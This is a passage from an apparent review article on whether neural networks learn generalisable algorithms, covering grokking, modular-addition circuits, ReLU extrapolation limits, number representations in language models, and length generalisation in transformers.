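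Their construction uses an idealised transformer whose attention either picks out tokens perfectly or averages them evenly, and whose numerical precision increases with text length. Real models blend tokens with softmax weights and round their numbers heavily. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) recounts that Li and colleagues had already obtained a related result with finite precision. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) come closer to real models by allowing both softmax and rounding, in a transformer whose number of layers and width grow with the logarithm of the text length. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format would be precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. Precision is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle for current models.

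### A rule within reach may still go unlearned

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. For Marcus's copying network, weights that copy every number exist, but training on even numbers did not produce them. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise state that their positive results do not imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps well. However, a proof that no setting of a network's weights can compute something does rule out learning it through training.

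Feng and colleagues tested learning separately by training small transformers on a million examples for each version of four tasks. The tasks were bracketed arithmetic, linear equations, finding the longest increasing sequence in a list, and counting the edits needed to turn one string into another. When the training examples included the working, models with three layers were almost perfect on new problems of the same size. Solving a system of five equations meant writing about 500 tokens without a mistake that changed the answer. When the examples contained only answers, accuracy was mostly below 60%, even for deeper models. The arithmetic model trained with working still scored above 95% when 30% of its training data had a missing step and a wrong token.

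The same researchers trained a model on expressions with 1 to 15 operators, and it did well on expressions with 16 to 18. They take this as a sign that it had learned the solution "to some extent". This is encouraging but weak evidence that the model learned a general rule, since the longest test expressions had only three more operators than the longest training expressions.

The training examples spelled out each step, so the researchers supplied the algorithm and the network had to learn to carry it out. This is useful for building a machine that evaluates expressions, but it is weaker evidence about whether a network can discover the rule from questions and answers, which is closer to the task Marcus gave his copying network.

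Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by imitating a standard search that tries a number, continues, and goes back if it gets stuck. Models that periodically replaced their working with a short summary, and so had less text to read, reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept all their working failed beyond a certain length. Larger models did better on long texts, while raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, as the theory for low-precision transformers would suggest. But the researchers add that transformers are hard to train on tasks that need only a machine with a fixed number of states, although their theorem implies that transformers can do these tasks. Even the more realistic theory therefore overestimates what transformers learn in practice.

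### An algorithm that training found

The best evidence that a network can learn an algorithm from examples comes from modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 7 = 3 modulo 12. Each number is a single token, and for numbers from 0 to p − 1 the task is a table of p × p sums. A researcher can train a network on part of the table and test it on the rest.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that a small network trained on arithmetic problems could fit its training examples completely while doing no better than chance on the others. If training continued long past that point, accuracy on the unseen examples sometimes rose to 100%, a delayed improvement they named grokking. It took longer with fewer training examples.

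In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer that had gone through this change on modular addition. They found that it was using trigonometry. For numbers modulo p, the procedure is as follows:

1. Place each number on a circle, with a at angle θa, where θ is a whole multiple of 360°/p. The network stores cos θa and sin θa.
2. Combine the two angles with the identity cos θ(a + b) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb, and the matching identity for the sine. The result is the position of the sum on the circle, and wrapping round happens automatically.
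3. Give each possible answer c the score cos θ(a + b − c). The score is 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

For 8 + 7 modulo 12 with θ = 30°, the angles are 240° and 210°, which add up to 450°, the same as 90°. That is the position of 3 on the circle. The answer 3 scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score about 0.87, so a small inaccuracy could change the result. The network therefore adds up the scores from several values of θ. If we also use θ = 150°, the neighbours score about −0.87 on the second circle, so their totals are 0, while the total for 3 is 2. No wrong answer has a total above 1.

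The network learned this procedure without being given it, and the procedure is correct for every pair in the table, including pairs that were not in training. This shows that networks can do more than store examples and blend similar ones. Researchers have since found structured algorithms in networks that learned to combine permutations, though they sometimes disagree about which algorithm a network uses.

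The long delay before the improvement comes from the training set-up and is not a sign that the network has suddenly understood a rule. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes the delay to the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit its training data quickly, but it does well on new data only when the weights are within a narrower range, and training may take a long time to bring them there. Using this explanation, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the algorithmic tasks.

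### The critics' reply

A table of sums modulo p is finite, and every number in it normally appears in training. The network has to fill in missing combinations of familiar numbers, which Marcus always accepted that networks could sometimes do. Modular addition also avoids the difficulties of ordinary addition, since there are no digits to line up, no carries to pass along and no way to test the network on longer inputs. A critic can therefore accept that the network uses the trigonometric procedure and still argue that it has learned a single table rather than addition in general.

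Recent experiments support this reply. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on modular addition and on combining permutations, or the rotations and reflections of a polygon. Each of these is a group, a set with an operation that obeys a few simple rules. One rule is that the set has an identity element, which leaves everything unchanged, as 0 does in addition. Kvinge and colleagues asked whether the networks had learned general facts about groups as well as the answers.

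The networks showed some evidence of learning commutativity, the fact that a + b = b + a. During training, they came to give matching answers to a + b and b + a sooner than to other pairs of sums with the same value. For numbers absent from the training sums, the rate of matching answers stayed above chance but did not recover to the near-perfect level seen on familiar numbers. The networks also often carried information about subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the larger one. A simple classifier reading a network's internal activity could usually recognise pairs from a subgroup better than pairs from a random set of the same size. The classifier's success varied between training runs, and it sometimes failed on networks that were accurate at the task.

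Kvinge and colleagues found no sign that the networks treated 0, the additive identity, as special. Accuracy on sums with 0 rose in step with accuracy on other sums. When they left some numbers out of the training sums entirely, no network could reliably infer that adding 0 to one of those numbers leaves it unchanged.

A person would get this right even with an unfamiliar symbol, because they could match the symbol in the question to the same symbol among the possible answers. The networks could not do this because they received the numbers in one-hot form, and the training sums gave them no way to learn what the code for a number missing from those sums meant. The final 1 in Marcus's copying task presents the same problem.

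### Where the two sides part

Both sides can accept nearly all of these results. They disagree about how far beyond the training distribution a trained network's rule will hold, which comes down to several questions that experiments can address:

- Can a network compute correctly with numbers larger than any in training, or does its fitted function go wrong outside the familiar range?
- Can it apply a procedure to longer inputs, when it has to line up more digits and carry out more steps?
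- Can theory predict which tasks will extend to longer inputs, for instance by asking whether a solution exists in C-RASP, a small formal language of counting and comparison?
- Can a network combine familiar parts in new ways, and do training methods such as meta-learning, which trains it on many related tasks, or reinforcement learning make this dependable?
- Can it chain more deductions than in training, and does it reason equally well about unfamiliar things?
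- Can today's reasoning models get long computations right from start to finish, or does compounding error eventually defeat them?

A third view is that networks should rely on outside tools for exact answers. A model could pass a sum to a calculator or a proof to a checker, so its own arithmetic and logic would not have to be perfect, but it would still have to state the problem correctly.

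## Numbers larger than any seen in training

A network that receives each number as a single quantity does not need to align digits or carry between them. How well it generalises to larger numbers then depends only on how the fitted function behaves beyond the training range.

### Straight lines beyond the data

The clearest results concern networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, which we can write as max(0, z). A network with one input x and a hidden layer of n such units computes

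f(x) = c + a₁ max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙ max(0, wₙx + bₙ).

Each term is flat on one side of the point x = −bᵢ/wᵢ and a sloping line on the other. The whole function therefore consists of straight pieces that meet at at most n corners. Training fits a curve by placing the corners so that the pieces follow it closely. Beyond the outermost corner, the last piece continues forever with the same slope. More layers add corners, but only a finite number.

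Suppose a network has learned y = x² from examples between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the curve has height 1 and slope 2, so the network continues roughly along the line y = 2x − 1. It predicts about 5 at x = 3, where the correct value is 9, and about 19 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100. The error is x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)², the square of the distance from the edge of the training data. More examples between −1 and 1 would improve the fit there but hardly change these predictions.

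A finite number of pieces guarantees only that the function becomes straight eventually, and the last corner could in principle lie far outside the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the function straightens quickly. Their theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network, meaning one hidden layer and an output layer, trained by gradient descent on squared error. Choose any direction v from the origin, go out a distance t, and then take a further step h. As t grows,

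f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → βᵥh,

where βᵥ is a constant slope for that direction. The slope is within ε of βᵥ once t is on the order of 1/ε.

With two inputs, a direction is a line of pairs in a fixed ratio, such as (1, 2), (10, 20) and (100, 200). The sums of these pairs are 3, 30 and 300, which lie on a straight line, so a ReLU network could in principle continue them. The products are 2, 200 and 20,000, which grow with the square of the distance from the origin, too fast for the network to match.

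The proof assumes an infinitely wide network whose weights start at random on a particular scale and move in vanishingly small steps. No real network meets these conditions, so Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths. They fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range and found an R² above 0.99 every time (1 is a perfect fit). The networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots.

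### When a straight line is the right answer

Doubling and adding are linear, so the network's tendency to continue in a straight line helps here. In the same idealised setting, Xu and colleagues prove that a network with d inputs can recover a linear rule exactly from 2d examples, provided those examples lie along d perpendicular directions and their opposites. With random examples, the network approaches the right rule as the number of examples grows, provided the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some inputs never changed sign in training or when one input stayed constant. Marcus's even numbers also keep one input constant, because their last binary digit is always 0. Pairs of positive numbers cover only a quarter of the directions in the plane, so the theorem does not apply to a network that learned to add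 from such pairs.

Even a linear rule has to be very accurate to give correct answers far from the training data. If a network has learned to double numbers with a slope of 2.001 instead of 2, its answers round to the correct whole number for inputs below 500, but for 5,000 it gives 10,005 instead of 10,000.

Non-linear tasks become learnable in this sense if the designer supplies the non-linear part. For multiplication of positive numbers, the designer can use the identity log(ab) = log a + log b. The network receives logarithms, and a fixed exponential at the end turns its output back into an ordinary number, so the network only has to learn addition. For y = x², the rule becomes log y = 2 log x, and a network that has learned the slope 2 gives 9 at x = 3, however narrow its training range was.

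Xu and colleagues tested the idea on finding the shortest route through a graph, which is a set of points joined by links of given lengths. A standard algorithm repeatedly updates the distance d to each point u:

new d(u) = the minimum, over all neighbours v, of d(v) + length of the link from v to u.

A network design that takes the minimum automatically only has to learn the addition, and it extrapolated well to larger graphs and unfamiliar link lengths. The more common design, which adds up the information from neighbours, also has to learn the minimum, and it extrapolated badly. The difference in performance was much smaller within the training distribution, so an ordinary held-out test would be a poor way to choose between the two designs.

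Changing the inputs can have the same effect. To predict how bodies move under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave a network the gravitational term for each pair of bodies, calculated with the inverse-square law, along with the masses and positions. The term added no new information, but it improved predictions for unfamiliar masses and distances. The main limitation of this approach is that someone had to know the law of gravity first.

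### Units built for arithmetic

In 2018, Andrew Trask and colleagues built the logarithm method into a reusable component, the neural arithmetic logic unit. One path through the unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, with a formula that pushes the weights towards −1, 0 or 1 so that the path can subtract, ignore or add each input. A second path does the same with the inputs' logarithms and then takes the exponential, which lets it multiply and divide. A gate between 0 and 1 mixes the two paths. If training sets the gate fully to one side and each weight to exactly −1, 0 or 1, the unit should give correct answers for positive numbers of practically any size.

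Training often fails to find those settings. Andreas Madsen and Alexander Rosenberg Johansen ran thousands of experiments with different starting weights and found that the units did not consistently learn to extrapolate, particularly in multiplication. A unit with its gate partly open can fit a narrow range of data but become less accurate outside it. In 2020, Madsen and Johansen proposed separate, simpler units for addition and multiplication, which found the right settings more often, though a designer must still decide where in the network to use each operation.

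The same problem affects functions that repeat. In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) tested units that compute x + sin²(ax), where training adjusts the frequency a. In one experiment, they trained a single unit on data generated by this formula with a = 1, starting from values of a between 0.7 and 1.3. Gradient descent found a = 1 in only a small fraction of runs, because most runs settled on a nearby value from which any small change made the fit worse.

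### Matching the mechanism behind the data

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) draw a general criterion from these successes and failures. They claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when it computes something "structurally equivalent" to the mechanism that generated the data. By this criterion, an approximation tuned to the training data is not enough, however accurate it is on that data.

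For a network that fits a curve, the criterion requires representability and observability. Representability means that the network can express the true function exactly. Observability means that the data determine which of the functions it can express is the true one. The absolute value |x| consists of two straight pieces, so a ReLU network can represent it. The network extrapolates with almost no error if it is trained on an interval that includes the corner at 0. If it were trained only on numbers from 1 to 5, the data would contain no evidence of the corner. A ReLU network can also represent a zigzag with fifty teeth, but a network trained on only three of them will not produce the other forty-seven.

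The contrast between |x| and x² is good evidence that representation matters. If too little data or too small a network caused the failure on x², we would expect failure on |x| too. Rocha and colleagues also fitted x² with networks of twelve hidden units, whose output can have at most twelve corners. Going from 5 to 150 examples cut the error inside the training range about eightfold, while the number of corners in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved the positions of the corners, and the fitted function still consisted of straight pieces.

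Many current models use smooth activation functions, which the ReLU theorem does not cover. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² on numbers from −3 to 3 with two of them:

- Sigmoid units, which compute 1/(1 + e^−z), level off at both ends. The network's output flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.
- GELU units, common in transformers, are nearly straight for large positive inputs and nearly 0 for large negative ones. One might therefore expect a GELU network to grow on one side and flatten on the other. In fact it grew on both sides, because some of its units face left and others face right. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100, where the truth is 40,000.

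Of 15 GELU networks of different sizes, 14 had outputs that grew in both directions. Smooth units therefore do not solve the problem, although the GELU network stayed fairly close to x² as far as ±6.

That last result also shows why the criterion is too strict as a general law. A wrong function can stay useful for some distance beyond the data, and in whole-number arithmetic, rounding can turn a close approximation into an exact answer. The criterion is convincing as an account of unlimited extrapolation, and it is easiest to apply when we already know the true mechanism, as we do for arithmetic. It does not cover whether training will find a function that the network can represent, which was the difficulty with the arithmetic units.

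### Circles and lines inside language models

A language model looks up a separate list of numbers for each token instead of receiving a number as a quantity, so nothing requires its entry for 58 to resemble its entry for 57. Training nevertheless produces orderly representations of numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found them in three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B), using all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99.

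They approximated a model's internal state for the number a with nine quantities. One is a itself, and the others are

cos(360° × a/T) and sin(360° × a/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

For each value of T, the numbers lie on a circle, and their positions repeat every T steps. On the circle for T = 10, the numbers 27, 37 and 87 share one point, because position depends only on the last digit. The circle for T = 100 separates them. Combining a circle with a straight line makes a helix. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's real internal state with a helical approximation, it had up to 86% of the real state's effect on the answer. The model then appears to combine the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, much as the small networks did in modular addition, though the researchers could not isolate the step that does this.

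Circles make GPT-J's number codes more precise. The researchers fitted a straight line to these codes with an R² of 0.997 and tried adding numbers by their positions along it. This method got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%. Neighbouring numbers lie too close together on the line, but a circle for the last digit keeps them well apart.

The four circles that give this precision all repeat after 100, so 27 and 127 occupy the same point on each circle, and only the straight-line part can distinguish them. Wrapping round is correct in modular addition but produces an error of 100 in ordinary addition. GPT-J's main straight-line direction also jumps sharply at 100, which suggests that the model stores three-digit numbers differently. A code fitted to numbers from 0 to 99 therefore gives little reason to expect correct sums with much larger ones.

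Even within the tested range, all three models did worse on larger numbers. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low 46% of the time and exactly 10 too high 28% of the time. The models' code for numbers is a better explanation than missed carries, because errors of −10 were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. Two answers that differ by 10 fall at the same points on the circles for 2, 5 and 10, so only the circle for 100 and the straight line separate them.

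### Rules tied to particular ranges

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons and argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each favour certain answers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, activates for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. For 226 − 68, many such rules together raise the score of the correct answer, 158, although no single rule picks it out.

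Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of them to a recognisable rule. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. There was no shortage of relevant rules on the problems the model got wrong, but together those rules gave the right answer slightly less support than on problems it got right.

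The two accounts overlap, since a neuron that responds to every tenth number is part of a circular code and also implements a rule about last digits. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic codes as one part of a larger mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark found weaker evidence for their procedure in Llama than in the other two models, and think Llama probably uses a modified version.

A rule about last digits works for numbers of any size, but a rule that favours answers between 150 and 180 does not help with an answer of 1,580, so the model would have to learn new rules of that kind for each new range. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found last-digit rules in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A blog review of the paper describes a feature, meaning a pattern of internal activity, that responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9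 and favours answers ending in 5. This rule is as valid for 1,036 + 2,059 as for 36 + 59. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because the tracing method described in *Circuit Tracing* works on a replacement model that imitates parts of the original.

If a model has general rules for last digits but only local rules for size, its answers to unfamiliar sums should have the correct last digits but be wrong elsewhere. The studies of GPT-J and Llama did not test this, because they used only numbers that fit in a single token. For Llama 3, these are numbers up to about 1,000, all of which probably appeared in its training data. Larger numbers are split into several tokens, so testing a language model beyond the familiar range usually also means giving it a longer input.

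### Near misses in multiplication

Wrong answers can also show how a model calculates. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small language models 16,991 multiplications, from one-digit numbers up to three-digit by four-digit numbers. The models had to answer without written steps or tools. Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, got 56.4% right. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so they were usually about the right size.

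The wrong digits also followed a pattern. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time. If the right digit was 4, for example, it tended to write 0, 2, 6 or 8. Random guessing would match the parity about 44% of the time, because four of the nine wrong digits share it. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were instead off by exactly one. Bolton and colleagues also tested an explanation from earlier work on addition, in which noise pushes a carry over the boundary to the next digit. It predicted the errors in these multiplications less well than assuming the same error rate everywhere.

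These errors suggest that the model works out the rough size of the answer and certain properties of its digits separately, and sometimes gets only one right. That would fit the mixture of lines, circles and heuristics in the studies of internal codes. The errors don't look like random slips or like one wrong rule applied throughout. A plausible size is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct, and a near miss is harder for a user to notice than an absurd answer.

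The pattern varies widely between models. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a smaller model that was slightly more accurate overall, preserved parity in 69.5% of its wrong tens digits, and the Llama and Gemma models did so no more often than chance. GPT-J's typical addition error, an answer 10 too high or too low, changes the parity of the tens digit. Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B stores parity more reliably than the exact digit. If so, it must do this for the tens digit specifically, because the parity of the whole product depends only on its last digit. They have not yet altered the model's internal activity to see whether the errors change, so the only evidence for this explanation is the pattern of errors.

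## Inputs longer than any seen in training

When a network reads numbers digit by digit, a larger number is a longer string of familiar symbols. The network has to apply the same steps to more columns, with digits in positions they did not occupy in training, rather than continue a curve beyond its data. Models trained on short sums usually fail at this unless their designers write the digits or number the positions differently.

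In 2021, Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues trained transformers with between 60 million and 3 billion weights to add numbers of up to 15 digits. All of them failed at 20 digits, regardless of size. Training on longer numbers helped, and some models trained on numbers of up to 50 digits could add 60-digit ones. A year later, Cem Anil and colleagues tested language models on other tasks. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task, did not make models of any size reliable on longer inputs. The models did much better when the prompt contained a few examples with the working written out.

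### Four faults in a three-digit sum

A low score on longer sums can result from several separate faults. Shintani trained small networks on two-digit sums that covered all 200 local cases of column addition, yet the networks failed on three-digit sums. Shintani removed the faults one at a time by adding training data aimed at each. In most of these experiments, a control network received the same amount of other data, to rule out extra training alone as the cause of any gain.

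The networks failed first on the layout, as they could add 49 and 07 but not the same numbers written as 049 and 007. Shintani tried simplified versions of three published designs that build the structure of addition into the network, for instance by tying each position to a place value. None got more than 0.02% of these sums completely right, although two raised the share of correct characters from 20% to about 35%. Only adding the new layout to the training data worked. This raised accuracy on the new layout to 44%, but accuracy on the original two-digit layout was only 59%, compared with 92% for the network trained on the original alone.

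Genuine three-digit sums still failed, because the networks wrote the incoming carry as the hundreds digit. Shintani added training sums chosen to correct this, and the networks began to give the right digit a higher score than the carry. Repeating old examples instead did not have this effect. Even with the added sums, at most 4.5% of the answers were completely right. When no carry entered the hundreds column, the networks got the first two digits of the answer right 69% of the time, but only 5% of those answers also had the last two digits right.

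The networks could produce the first digits of an answer without getting the last digits right. More training on the first digits barely helped, and training on the last two digits alone helped somewhat. Training on the last digits together with the correct first digits helped most. It raised the one-layer network's accuracy from 31% to 54% on sums with no carry into the hundreds, and from 42% to 70% on sums with such a carry. A two-layer network reached 72 to 75%.

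Almost all the remaining errors were in the tens digit. A final set of examples aimed at these errors raised accuracy on the hardest sums, those with a carry into the thousands, from 66% to 82%.

After four rounds of repair, the network still got nearly one in five of the hardest three-digit sums wrong. The repairs are good evidence of what the faults were, but they are not evidence that the network can extend addition by itself, because Shintani had to find each fault and supply data for it. No one could test the repaired network on four-digit sums, because these networks accept at most 13 characters and a four-digit sum in this format takes 15.

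### New positions and misaligned digits

Suppose a network with learned position signals trains on sums of two 15-digit numbers. The first number takes up positions 1 to 15, the second 17 to 31, and the answer 33 to 48. In a sum of two 20-digit numbers, the answer runs from position 43 to 63. Training never adjusted the signals for positions 49 to 63, so they are still random. Other positions change roles, such as position 35, which held a digit of the answer in training and now holds a digit of the second number.

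Recording only the distance between tokens avoids the random entries, but it does not line up the digits. The two units digits are 16 places apart in the 15-digit sum and 21 places apart in the 20-digit one. A network that has learned to add digits 16 places apart will therefore add digits from different columns in the 20-digit sum.

The order in which a model writes the answer's digits also matters. A model that writes the leading digit first has to work out every carry before it starts, since 4,999 + 5,000 begins with a 9 and 4,999 + 5,001 begins with a 1. If it writes the units first, each digit depends only on its own column and the carry from the column before. Nayoung Lee and colleagues found that small transformers learn addition from far fewer examples when the answer's digits are reversed. Reversal alone did not enable their models to add numbers longer than those in training, but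 most later methods include it.

Index hints are labels written next to the digits. For example, 47 + 35 becomes a4b7 + a3b5, and the network can find the digits of a column by matching letters. If the labels in each training example start from a random point in a long list, training also covers labels that only a long sum would otherwise need. In 2024, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues combined hints with reversed digits and a flexible position encoding, and their network learned from numbers of up to 40 digits to add numbers of 100 digits. Success varied greatly between training runs, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

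A designer can put each digit's place value into the position encoding. Abacus embeddings, introduced by Sean McLeish and colleagues in 2024, restart the count at the beginning of every number, so when the digits are reversed, both units digits get the same position. Position coupling, by Hanseul Cho and colleagues, gives one shared position to all digits with the same place value, including those in the answer. Both methods start the count at a random point during training. Models with Abacus embeddings trained on 20-digit numbers were up to 99% accurate at 100 digits, and models with position coupling generalised from 30 digits to 200.

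These successes seem to conflict with Shintani's finding that networks with such encodings got more characters right in the new layout but almost never got a whole sum right. Shintani used simplified encodings and tiny networks, but the training data may explain more of the difference. All the training numbers had the same length, so training did little to favour place value over fixed positions, which worked just as well.

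*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examines how much of the procedure for addition an encoding of this kind provides. It tested models on numbers one or two digits longer than any in training, and then on numbers three or four digits longer. Several structured ways of writing the numbers helped with the slightly longer sums, but most of the longer ones remained unsolved. The paper also tested an Abacus-style encoding on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. It concludes that transformers are capable of such sums, but that knowing which digits belong together is different from having a procedure for adding them. In an Abacus encoding, the designer supplies the alignment of the digits, but the network still has to learn the rule for carrying from examples.

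### Attention over more tokens

Even with perfect alignment, attention can become less focused as the input grows. The softmax weights always add up to 1, so every extra token takes a share. If the token that the network needs scores higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens by an amount g, its weight is

eᵍ / (eᵍ + n − 1).

If the right digit's attention score is g = 5 higher than every other token's, softmax gives that digit 89% of the weight in a 20-token input and 13% in a 1,000-token input. In the longer input, the network mostly averages irrelevant digits, even though the right digit still has the highest score.

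To keep the weight steady, g must grow with the logarithm of n. Some designs therefore multiply all scores by a factor that increases with length. If the factor is 1 at 20 tokens and grows in proportion to log n, the gap at 1,000 tokens becomes 11.5 and the weight is 99%. Another option is to let each token attend only to a fixed number of neighbours. That suits many language tasks, but in a sum written on one line, the two digits of a column move further apart as the numbers get longer, so a fixed window is eventually too short to include both.

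### A separate solution for each length

A network might also learn a separate method for each training length, which would leave it with no method for a new one. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues at Qualcomm tested for this in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026). Their main task was to add a list of numbers modulo m. Each number is a single token, so there are no digits to line up, and length means the number of terms. The network only has to keep a running total, a simple form of state tracking.

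They compared a six-layer transformer with recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and keep a fixed-size internal state. The training data took three forms:

- the final total alone
- the running totals written out after the list, as in a chain of thought
- the running totals alongside the items, one for each

At twice the longest training length, the transformer stayed near chance whether it had trained on final totals alone, with a running total alongside each item, or with a chain of thought that wrote out the totals after the list. The failure with a chain of thought is the most informative, because the transformer had learned that version at the training lengths. With final totals alone, it usually failed to learn the task except at the shortest lengths and smallest moduli, so its failure on longer lists is only weak evidence about generalisation. Recurrent networks that trained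 with a total alongside each item were almost always perfect at double length, but they also mostly fell to near chance when they had to write out the totals after the list, probably because a fixed-size state cannot hold the whole list.

The transformer in this study follows the design of GPT-2, which learns a vector for each position in the input. If Ebrahimi and colleagues kept that feature, the vectors for positions beyond the training length stayed at their random initial values, which alone could explain the collapse.

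Another of their measurements avoids this problem, because it uses only lengths that occur in training. They counted how many examples a network needs to learn all lengths from 2 to L together, and compared this with the total for separate networks that each learn one length:

κ = (sum of the examples needed for each length separately) / (examples needed for all lengths together).

κ is the number of examples needed to learn the lengths separately divided by the number needed to learn them together, so it is greater than 1 if training on one length helps with the others. On sums modulo 5, κ was 0.28 for the transformer with a chain of thought, which means that learning the lengths together took about 3.6 times as many examples as learning them separately. Recurrent networks had values well above 1, except when they had to write the totals after the list. This is good evidence that transformers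 tend not to learn a reusable step on this task, even when their training examples show one explicitly.

The lack of sharing also means that the transformer needs more training data. The transformer needed about 2 million examples to learn sums modulo 5 of up to 20 terms with a running total alongside each item, while a recurrent network needed 80. With a chain of thought, the transformer needed 1,700.

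### Repeating the same layers

A looped transformer passes its data through the same few layers repeatedly, and it can make more passes for a longer input. This removes an ordinary transformer's fixed limit on sequential steps and encourages the network to learn one step it can reuse.

Results vary greatly between tasks. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), tiny looped networks trained on expressions with one or two levels of brackets made no errors when evaluating expressions modulo 10 with up to 30 levels. The paper tested 100 problems at each depth and counted only the training runs that had converged. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), by contrast, models trained to add numbers of 1 to 8 digits got only 15 to 17% of answer tokens right at 32 digits, even though they were shown the correct preceding digits at each step. Guessing digits would give about 10%.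 On long expressions in modular arithmetic, one looped model averaged 67%, with a standard deviation of 40 points across three training runs, compared with 24% for an ordinary transformer.

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) looked inside two looped designs to see what the designs reuse and why it stops working. The main task was to start from an entity and follow a chain of relations, such as a person's mother, then her employer, then the employer's city. The researchers trained the networks only on final answers, with inputs of up to 12 tokens.

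In one design, the network keeps the current entity at the position where it will write the answer. On each pass, it attends to the next relation and updates the entity. Liang and colleagues could read the correct entity from that position after every step, even in inputs of 15 tokens. In the other design, the current entity moves along the sequence towards the end. Both networks had therefore learned a step they could apply beyond the training length.

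The step eventually fails because the internal state it works on deteriorates. On 30-token inputs, the first design got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. When the researchers replaced the state at the answer position with the state from a 20-token version of the same problem, accuracy rose to 84%. The network could still apply the rule, but the state was damaged. In the second design, Liang and colleagues could still identify the entity 97% of the time after extra passes, but the network could barely use it, and the score for the correct next entity had dropped from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding one fixed pattern to the state raised the score to 0.70.

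The networks rarely recovered from an error, so errors compounded. Accuracy could also fall faster than it would with a constant chance of error at each step, because the states deteriorated with depth. Extra passes do not repair the damage and can change a correct answer. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) therefore has the network learn when to stop.

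Liang and colleagues also show that a network can answer a long problem correctly without carrying out every step. In one of their tasks, each step multiplies the current number by the next input and adds 1, modulo M. If M is 50 and two successive inputs are 10 and 5, a starting value s becomes 10s + 1 and then 50s + 6, which is 6 modulo 50 whatever s was. The network can therefore ignore everything before those two inputs. If M is prime, such a shortcut exists only when an input is a multiple of M, because every other step can be undone. The first design succeeded on longer inputs for every composite M tested but for only one of the three primes, and the second design failed on all three primes. Ordinary addition allows a similar shortcut, since any column whose digits add up to less than 9 stops a carry from further right. A fair test of length therefore has to include long runs of carries,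 which random numbers seldom produce.

### Training on longer answers, and training for less time

In 2025, Nayoung Lee and colleagues gradually lengthened the training examples, whereas the remedies described so far try to make a network jump from short inputs to much longer ones. They trained a transformer to add numbers of up to 10 digits, then had it answer slightly longer problems. They filtered out suspicious answers, for example by keeping only those on which several models agreed, then trained on the rest and repeated the process. The models reached 100-digit addition with no sign of levelling off.

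In each round, the model only has to go slightly beyond its training data, where it is more often right than it would be further out. The method depends on the filter, because any wrong answer that passes becomes training data for the next round. It also doesn't guarantee correct answers to sums much longer than those in the last round.

Brösamle and Eckstein avoid the need for longer inputs in another way. Periodic summaries in their Sudoku models keep each stretch of text about as long as in training, while the whole computation becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer. They call this significantly simpler than generalising to longer inputs, where they think large gains are still hard to achieve reliably.

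Too much training can also reduce performance on longer inputs. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, trained a transformer with 400 million weights on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested it on texts two to four times as long. With weight decay, a common technique that pulls all weights towards 0 during training, performance on the longer texts was best after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, the score peaked at 44,000 steps and the peak was 55% higher, but further training still cut the score to almost half its maximum. Testing only at the training length would not reveal this decline.

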